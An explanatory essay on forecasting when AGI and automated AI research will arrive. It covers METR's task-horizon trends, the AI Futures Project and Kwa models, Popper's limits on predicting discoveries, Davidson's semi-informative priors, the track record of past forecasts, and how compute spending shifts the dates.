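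Later stages deal with *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this as well, people are no longer needed for AI research. In some runs AI then reaches superintelligence within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power arrives. With Lifland's settings, 38% of runs had a loop in which better research taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

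Much of the range in forecasts for the automated coder comes from how AI's task horizon is assumed to grow. A steady doubling time gives exponential growth, but Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before. They argue that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would require an unlimited horizon, and exponential growth cannot produce one by any finite date.

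A small change in this assumption has a large effect. In another invented example, the first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more. Three doublings take about 16, 18 and 20 months in these three cases, which would be hard to tell apart on a noisy chart, but fourteen doublings take about 4, 7 and 14 years. In the first case, even an infinite number of doublings would take only five years, because the times form a series with a finite sum, 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

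Kokotajlo found the same sensitivity in the real model. Replacing only his superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, moved the prediction to 2030.

The strongest published criticism comes from Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original study. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he points out that the parameter for whether doublings get easier could alone move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle that parameter. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* likewise finds little support so far for superexponential growth in METR's measure, but it finds more with a measure that compares AI with human reliability at each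 task length. Better data may be slow to come, because exponential and superexponential curves differ most clearly at long horizons, where METR's tasks run out. Longer tasks are also exponentially more expensive to build and time.

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters in place of 33 and does without time horizons:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

In the first line, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement, which depends on human labor L, computing power C, and the share f of research tasks that AI has automated. People do only the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the effective labor, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and extra computing power help, while β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. In the second line, f rises along an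 S-shaped curve as effective compute, C·S, grows. E is the level of effective compute at which AI has automated half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation after that.

The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and most of the simulated paths get there by the early to mid-2030s. Kwa says a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. He chose several assumptions to be conservative, including a rule that AI never automates everything. But he describes the parameter values as educated guesses, spent about fifteen hours on the exercise, and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. He claims that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed".

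The AI Futures Project accepted much of the criticism. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had already shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. The second change removes only about 1.6 doublings, or six months on an exponential curve. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite horizon, and added two other ways to measure progress toward such a coder.

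The preferred method is based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. He expected (uplift − 1) to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The uncertainty is mostly about current uplift. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. If the other assumptions stay the same, starting from 4x takes 13 months and starting from 1.04x takes 44.

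The other new measure extrapolates an AI company's revenue to the level that an automated coder might bring in. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

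### Where the decades come from

The late end of these forecasts comes largely from judgment outside the model. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90% chance by 2062. His own forecast, which allowed for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data, had a median of mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The adjustment added less than two years to the median but 23 years to the late end. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead also lowered his model's probabilities, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he thought they were too confident.

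Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* is unusually frank about the same step. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. METR's trend supports the early dates. His main reason for placing the remaining 25% after 2045 is "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

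Another calculation with invented numbers shows how such doubts can produce a range of decades. It assumes a 70% chance that the present trend continues, in which case AGI arrives between one and four years from now, with every date equally likely. It also assumes a 30% chance that the trend fails, in which case AGI has the same odds of arriving each year and a median wait of twenty years. The combined forecast has a median of about three years and an 80% interval from 1.4 to 32 years. That is close to the shape of Kokotajlo's curve, although neither growth rate nor task length contributed more than a few years of uncertainty.

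The late end also depends heavily on how much the forecaster doubts the trend. With a 40% chance that the trend fails, the late end moves from 32 years to 40. With a 10% chance, it falls to just under four years, because nearly 90% of the probability is now inside the trend. Two people who accept the same data and doubling time but disagree modestly about whether the trend will continue could therefore publish intervals that differ in length by a factor of more than ten.

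There is no good way to calculate the chance that a trend will continue. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. METR's series covers about seven years, so the rule would support extrapolating it for another seven. The group says it would not confidently extend the trend for thirty years, although its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

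### Is scaling current methods enough?

The biggest reason to doubt the trend is that present methods may lack something AGI requires. *Scaling* means improving AI by using more computing power, data and training within broadly the same approach. If scaling is enough to produce AGI, the growth rates in these models are a fair guide to the date, but if not, effective compute could pass every estimated requirement without producing it.

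80,000 Hours (2025), a career-advice nonprofit, set out the skeptical case even though it thinks AGI by 2030 is quite possible. Scaling has helped most with tasks that have clear goals and results that can be checked quickly, such as writing software or diagnosing an illness. It has helped less with messy situations that develop over time, such as guiding a patient through six months of treatment. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and argues that the current approach has a fatal flaw and needs new ideas, which might take time to find.

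METR's tasks are open to this objection. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Developers began using much more reinforcement learning in 2024, when the trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace, about tenfold a year, will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and can no longer grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* still gives a median of three years to AGI, so expecting a return to the older trend is a much milder doubt than Chollet's.

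Some evidence counts against the skeptics. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as whether the surroundings change during the work. AI did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but it improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also finds that human working time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, despite a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. These results make the trend more credible within METR's suite, but the suite contains only work that can be scored automatically, so they cannot show whether the trend holds for other work.

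Kokotajlo makes a broader argument from the past ten years, in which AI overcame one supposed limit after another. He does take two present limits seriously. AI systems need far more data than people to learn something, and they do not keep learning from experience as an employee does. He thinks human-level ability in both could be a few years away, but says he does not know. His main reply is that AI may be able to automate AI research without reaching that level in either. Companies could train much larger versions of present systems on longer and more varied tasks. They could also pool what thousands of working copies learn and update the system regularly, which might make up for each copy's slow learning. Kwa adds that developers have already found several things to scale, including initial training, reinforcement learning and computing power used while answering, and that one or two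 more would keep progress going.

A skeptic can reply that each of these worked best where success was easy to measure, and that research taste is hard to measure. Much therefore depends on whether AI research needs the missing abilities. If present methods can automate the research without them, automated researchers could look for ways to develop them, and a flaw like the one Chollet describes might delay AGI by only a few years. If the research does need them, people will first have to discover how to develop them, and the growth rates in these models can't be used to predict when that will happen.

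## Can the timing of discoveries be predicted at all?

If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, forecasting its date means forecasting when somebody will have them. Some philosophers think that is impossible in principle. Karl Popper made the best-known case. He aimed it at Marxists and others who believed that history follows laws towards a fixed end, a belief he called historicism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the argument has three steps:

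1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can work out scientifically what it will know later.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. If a mathematician could write out today the proof she will find next year, she would already have the proof. Popper thought this step "convincing in itself", according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*. He admitted that he had not refuted historicism before, and claimed that this argument did so "for strictly logical reasons".

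Alasdair MacIntyre applied the same reasoning to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that predicting an invention in detail already amounts to making it. Suppose somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and by doing so invents the wheel.

### Predicting a date without knowing the discovery

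Both arguments rule out predicting the content of a discovery, but not its date. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. That prediction describes what the invention will do but not how it works, so the forecaster could make it without inventing anything. Forecasts of AGI are of this kind. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought capabilities were probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind them, because people have stronger incentives to achieve a capability than to achieve it by a particular method.

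Popper's argument also doesn't prevent anyone from counting discoveries. AI Impacts looked at notable mathematical conjectures and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. At that rate, a hypothetical set of 1,000 independent open conjectures would yield about six solutions a year, and rarely fewer than two or more than eleven. We can estimate this without knowing any of the proofs. But for a single conjecture, which is the closer analogy to AGI, the same rate gives an 80% interval of about 18 to 390 years for the time until it is resolved.

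Popper had another objection, which is more damaging to AI forecasts. He distinguished scientific laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Forecasters therefore need to explain a trend before basing a prediction on it. He accepted conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow"). Unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, and modern society is none of these.

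The mathematical conjectures illustrate his point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and in October OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. If those results hold up, the rate of 1 in 170 is no longer much use, because it comes from a period when only people were looking for proofs.

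METR's doubling time is also a trend in Popper's sense. He did not deny that trends were useful in practice. The models described earlier partly meet his demand for an explanation, because they derive progress from computing power, staff and automation, but their forecasts still depend on those causes continuing to work as they have.

How well anyone can predict when AI will arrive depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, separate "grind" (lots of hard work and money) from "insight" (new and unexpected ideas). People predict grind fairly well. Video games involve plenty of creative work, but studios' release dates are usually optimistic rather than absurd. In computing, the efforts of many engineers averaged out for decades into the steady growth of Moore's law. Insight is much harder to predict, especially when nobody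 can say which insights are missing. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster can make a good case that AI needs nothing else. The dispute over scaling is largely about whether anyone has made that case.

### A chance of success every year

A forecaster who cannot foresee a discovery can still ask how often efforts like this one succeed. The oldest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, the method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every chance between 0 and 100% counts as equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

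1 / (n + 2)

An easy way to remember this is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which then holds one success in n + 2 trials. The chance that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He counted from 1956, the usual date for the start of AI as a field. By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of sixteen more years without it was 65/81, or 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

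Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026, with 70 failures, gives a 12% chance of success by 2036. The median is 71 years away, in 2097, and the 80% interval runs from about 8 years to about 640. The late end of this interval is 81 times as far away as the early end, compared with about 22 times in the opening illustration. The interval is wider under Laplace's rule because the forecaster no longer knows the yearly odds exactly and has to learn them from a record that contains no successes. A forecaster who knew only that AI had not yet succeeded should give a range of centuries, so a range of decades reflects a good deal of other evidence or opinion.

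Davidson did not believe the 20% estimate, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and so implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of reaching AGI within ten years. The result also depends on the length the forecaster chooses for a trial. The chance for the first decade falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

His *semi-informative priors* replace the 50% with a more sensible starting chance, the *first-trial probability*. If that chance is 1/N, then with his preferred settings the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

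m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. With N = 100 it is 8.9%, and with N = 1,000 it is 1.5%.

Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. He listed 11 ambitious goals that serious scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures such a list leaves out, he arrived at 1/300 as a conservative figure and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He also argued that technologies that transform work and society are so rare that AGI's yearly chance should be below about 1/130. The mathematical conjectures suggested 1/170, but he gave them the least weight because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. He settled on 1/300 but described all the arguments as fairly weak.

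If the chance of developing AGI in the first year of trying was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. The long wait since 1956 is therefore weak evidence that AGI is still far off. Anyone who in 2020 put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have relied mostly on a belief that AGI would have looked centuries away even in 1956.

### Changing the starting date and the unit of effort

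The forecast depends on the year the count starts. Besides 1956, the full report, published by Open Philanthropy, tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 19% counting from 2000, 12% from 1956 and 3.7% from 1650. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the chance stays between 1.2% and 1.5% for all three years, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few more failures.

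One could even start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. That gives about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to 1% to 7%.

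The unit of effort matters more. A calendar year counts the same whether a hundred people are working on AI or a hundred thousand. Davidson's first alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. A field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials each year, and a faster-growing field has more. The number of published AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while the total number of US researchers had grown by 4.3%. That difference roughly doubled his central estimate, from 4% to 8%.

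His second alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending much more on it, so many trials would occur before 2036.

| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
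| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

As of the end of 2020, Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%. It gave 30% of the initial weight to each unit and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Other choices he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was only 20%.

These chances look very low beside the forecasts of late 2026, mainly because the method ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought that ignoring AI systems' abilities made his near-term chances too high, since the systems of the day were so far from AGI. Someone correcting for this in 2026 would probably raise the chances.

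A reader responding to *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* makes a more basic objection and calls the method useless. The reader doubts that it makes sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone give it a probability that governs all later ones. Davidson agrees that AI research is not literally a series of identical trials, but replies that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of guesses about the total effort AGI will take, and that the answer depends mainly on those guesses. When he tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chance of AGI began much lower, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but the result still rests on comparisons that he himself considers weak.

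A forecast of the singularity needs still more of these guesses. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, multiplied three probabilities, each with a range he considered reasonable. He allowed 10–90% for human-level AI within a century, 10–90% for such AI then improving itself rapidly, and 20–90% for the result transforming the world beyond recognition. The product runs from 0.2% to just over 70%. He argued that justifying a probability outside these ranges would require an understanding of the brain and of AI that nobody had.

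### The record up to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala tested how well people had predicted AI, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the date for a 50% chance if there was one, and the median answer if the source reported a group of experts. If a prediction concerned partial AI or superintelligence, he used its date without correcting for the difference.

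The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. In 34 of the 95 predictions, the date was 16 to 25 years away, the most common range. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the time from prediction to predicted date followed much the same pattern in those as in the rest.

The paper's often-cited finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data never recorded who was an expert. The column that the analysis used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction had been justified, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*,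 confirmed that a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data led to a flawed conclusion in the paper.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% fell more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner, perhaps because they know more or because optimists choose that work.

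Predictions still clustered around twenty years away after the correction, at least outside the last group. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important and late enough that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. Muehlhauser suggests a milder explanation, that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years because they see no clear path to an earlier arrival and think that naming a later date would be overconfident. He judged by eye from a chart of past predictions that the median predicted date had moved about a year later with each passing year.

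Even a sensible forecaster's date can slip in this way. If the odds are the same every year, the median date stays the same number of years away until the event happens. Under Laplace's rule, it moves back even faster, by two years for each year that passes without the event. The slippage would be a fault only if the forecasters had good evidence that AGI was getting closer and ignored it.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit. The law is named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes noticed that colleagues who predicted that human minds would be copied into computers tended to expect it around the time they turned 70. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the AI predictions. Only 12 of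 these, or 22%, put AI within five years of that date, before or after. As a rough comparison using hypothetical numbers, if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would fall within a ten-year window by chance. The evidence doesn't support the law in this strict form.

AI researchers have sometimes promised too much, but less often than is popularly believed. Muehlhauser found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. In a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, almost all the computer scientists expected human-level computing to be more than twenty years away. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s mostly concerned commercial programs for narrow tasks. In 2016, Muehlhauser said he could "confidently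 predict" that no AI would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. He was right, although his 70% interval, from 10 to 120 years, was so wide that it allowed for almost any outcome.

Even the 95 predictions provide less evidence than 95 independent forecasts would. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Several people also appear more than once. Hardly any of the forecasters had ever learned whether one of their earlier forecasts was right, and psychologists have found that such feedback is one of the things experts need to improve their judgment.

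### Forecasts scored since 2025

Forecasters now get some of that feedback, because they predict test scores and revenues a year or two ahead. Todd's October 2026 review compares many such predictions with what happened. He had published a case for AGI by 2030 in March 2025 and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel that August, so his comparisons include several of the institute's questions as well as his own mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test.

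| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
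| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical panelist underestimated the results by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

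Mathematics produced the largest surprise. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd's miss alone would not prove much, since events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen, but the survey's median of 2054 is harder to excuse.

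These misses mostly share one cause, so they aren't five or six separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If progress had returned to the older pace, nearly all of the same forecasts might have looked too high. Todd also says he misread the scale of the tests. Raising a score from 10% to 20% can be no harder than raising it from 2% to 4%, but he had intuitively expected a step of that difficulty to take the score from 10% to only 12%.

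Forecasters also did well on AI's economic effects, which matter a great deal for predicting when AI will transform society. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. Someone who moved every AI forecast earlier because of the test scores would have got the economy wrong. In the survey of about 400 forecasters mentioned earlier, people who expected AGI soon were no better than the others at predicting the next year's scores, so the recent record doesn't show whose AGI date is best.

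The scenario *AI 2027* does well in Todd's comparison. He cites an August 2026 update in which the AI Futures Project estimated that the world had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The group was grading its own work, but at least one of its published figures turned out too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If the same pace continued, an event that the scenario places thirty months after its April 2025 publication would arrive between three and thirteen months late, some time in 2028. The pace is far from certain to continue, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the months graded so far contain little of that.

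### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, has since revised his forecasts several times. He moved his dates later around the turn of 2026 and earlier again from April, and by late November he expected superintelligence in 2027. People reporting these changes often confuse one of his milestones with another.

A news story that still gives 2034, the date The Independent reported for superintelligence, is badly out of date. Comparing 2034 with his April date of mid-2028 would also wrongly suggest that he moved his forecast by six years, because the April date is for an automated coder rather than superintelligence.

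A good forecaster can change their mind this often. New evidence should move a forecast, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction beforehand. Anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year has a reason to move it now. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, which is consistent with that rule. The average AGI forecast on Metaculus looks more suspicious because it came about 45 years closer in five years. One large surprise could explain the change, but so could a habit of adjusting too little each time, as Todd did when he split the difference between two trends.

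Between the turn of the year and April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the remaining wait for an automated coder by roughly a third. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon because of newer data. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, but that was a judgment about how much progress remained, which he could change without any new discovery.

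## How much does the date depend on investment and computing power?

The growth rates behind these forecasts depend on continued investment. AI developers spend money on chips and the buildings and electricity needed to run them. More chips let developers train larger systems and run more experiments, which teach researchers how to get better results from the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, most of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development goes to experiments and other work, not final training runs. If spending stopped growing, training runs would grow more slowly, and so would researchers' capacity to test new ideas.

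### How fast each part is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The cost of training has grown 3.5x a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves about 1.4x a year that higher spending doesn't explain, and most of that comes from better chips. The performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, though the gains come in spurts when a new generation of chips appears.

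The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. Researchers infer it from how much less computing a newer system needs to match an older one, and their central estimates agree more closely than the data justify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3x a year, and Amodei guessed 4x. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*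 (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) infers 3.5x from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval from about 1.9x to 37x.

### What happens if spending stops growing

Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's best system has, a figure invented for illustration. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and the wait is log(10,000) / log(15) = 3.4 years. If AGI needs 100 million times as much, the wait is 6.8 years.

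The other rows of the table assume growth continues for two years and then slows. In the second row, training compute grows only as fast as the supply of chips. In the third, spending stays flat and compute grows 1.4x a year through better chips alone. In the last row, algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, also halves, so algorithms improve about 1.7x a year instead of 3x.

| After the first two years | Growth of effective compute | Wait if AGI needs 10,000x | Wait if AGI needs 100 million x |
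|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 15x a year | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Training compute slows to 2.5x a year | 7.5x a year | 3.9 years | 8.5 years |
| Spending stops growing | 4.2x a year | 4.6 years | 11.1 years |
| Spending stops growing and algorithmic progress halves | 2.4x a year | 6.3 years | 16.7 years |

Spending affects the date most when AGI is far away. In the 10,000x case, AI covers more than half of the distance (in orders of magnitude) before anything slows down, so even the worst row adds less than three years. In the 100 million x case, it covers less than a third, and the worst row adds almost ten years. Someone who thinks AGI is far away therefore has to forecast what investors will do, which someone who thinks it is very close can largely ignore.

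Extra money also brings the date forward less than a shortage delays it. If developers somehow immediately raised the growth of training compute from 5x to 10x a year, the two waits would fall only to 2.7 and 5.4 years.

Uncertainty about the present rates has effects of a similar size, at least for the nearer target. The 4x-to-6x interval for training compute moves the 3.4-year wait only between 3.2 and 3.7 years, but Whitfill and colleagues' interval for algorithms moves it between 1.8 and 4.0 years. For the farther target, the algorithms interval gives waits of 3.5 to 8.1 years, a smaller range than the spending scenarios produce.

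### Would algorithms slow down too?

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether algorithmic progress slows when spending does. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it should, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the computing power used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help.

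When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total compute. Halving the growth rate of total compute therefore doubles the time horizon's doubling time.

This result is harsher than the last row of the table. A fall from 5x to 1.4x a year cuts the growth of compute, measured in orders of magnitude, by almost four-fifths, so algorithmic progress would fall by the same proportion instead of by half. In the illustration, the waits would become 8.7 and 25 years. The requirement is the same for the 6.8-year and 25-year waits, so the difference between them comes entirely from what happens to spending and its effect on research.

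Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI, using the company's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, reported by The Information in 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, then grows more slowly. They assumed that the slower growth rate of 2029–2030 would continue. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it would reach the same time horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because AI would be further from that milestone when the slowdown began.

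Whitfill and colleagues also checked one of their model's assumptions, that a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by about the same percentage. They compared large and small versions of two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the versions within each family differ in computing power but use nearly the same algorithms. On average, ten times as much training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over four orders of magnitude but flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families of models and most of the time horizons were inferred from other tests.

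A more serious limit of the model is its assumption that a shortage of computing power holds back algorithmic progress but a shortage of researchers does not. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a software-only singularity from the start. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But that calculation assumes researchers increase at the rate of OpenAI's human staff, about 1.6x a year, and does not cover a company with a million automated researchers. If Kokotajlo is right that such researchers could find much better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, a slowdown in spending after 2028 might hardly matter.

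On METR's newer measurements, as calculated earlier, AI reaches the one-month time horizon in 2027 or early 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections would begin. The forecast of a four-year delay to that milestone therefore looks out of date, although the same reasoning still applies to harder milestones.

### The argument that 2030 is a turning point

Todd's 2025 case for AGI by 2030 relies on computing power and research effort growing at rates they cannot sustain, so it also implies that progress will become less likely after 2030. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours restated the argument and expected bottlenecks to appear by 2030, possibly sooner. It wrote that if AGI has not arrived by then, "progress could seriously slow down." The same bottlenecks would limit how much automated researchers could speed up progress.

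This implies a forecast with a peak in the next few years and a long tail after it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of AGI is 15% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 3% a year after that. The median wait from the start of 2027 is 5.4 years, and the 80% interval runs from about eight months to 58 years. If the chance stayed at 15% a year, the median would be 4.3 years and the interval would end at about 14 years. The slowdown therefore adds about a year to the median and 44 years to the upper end of the interval.

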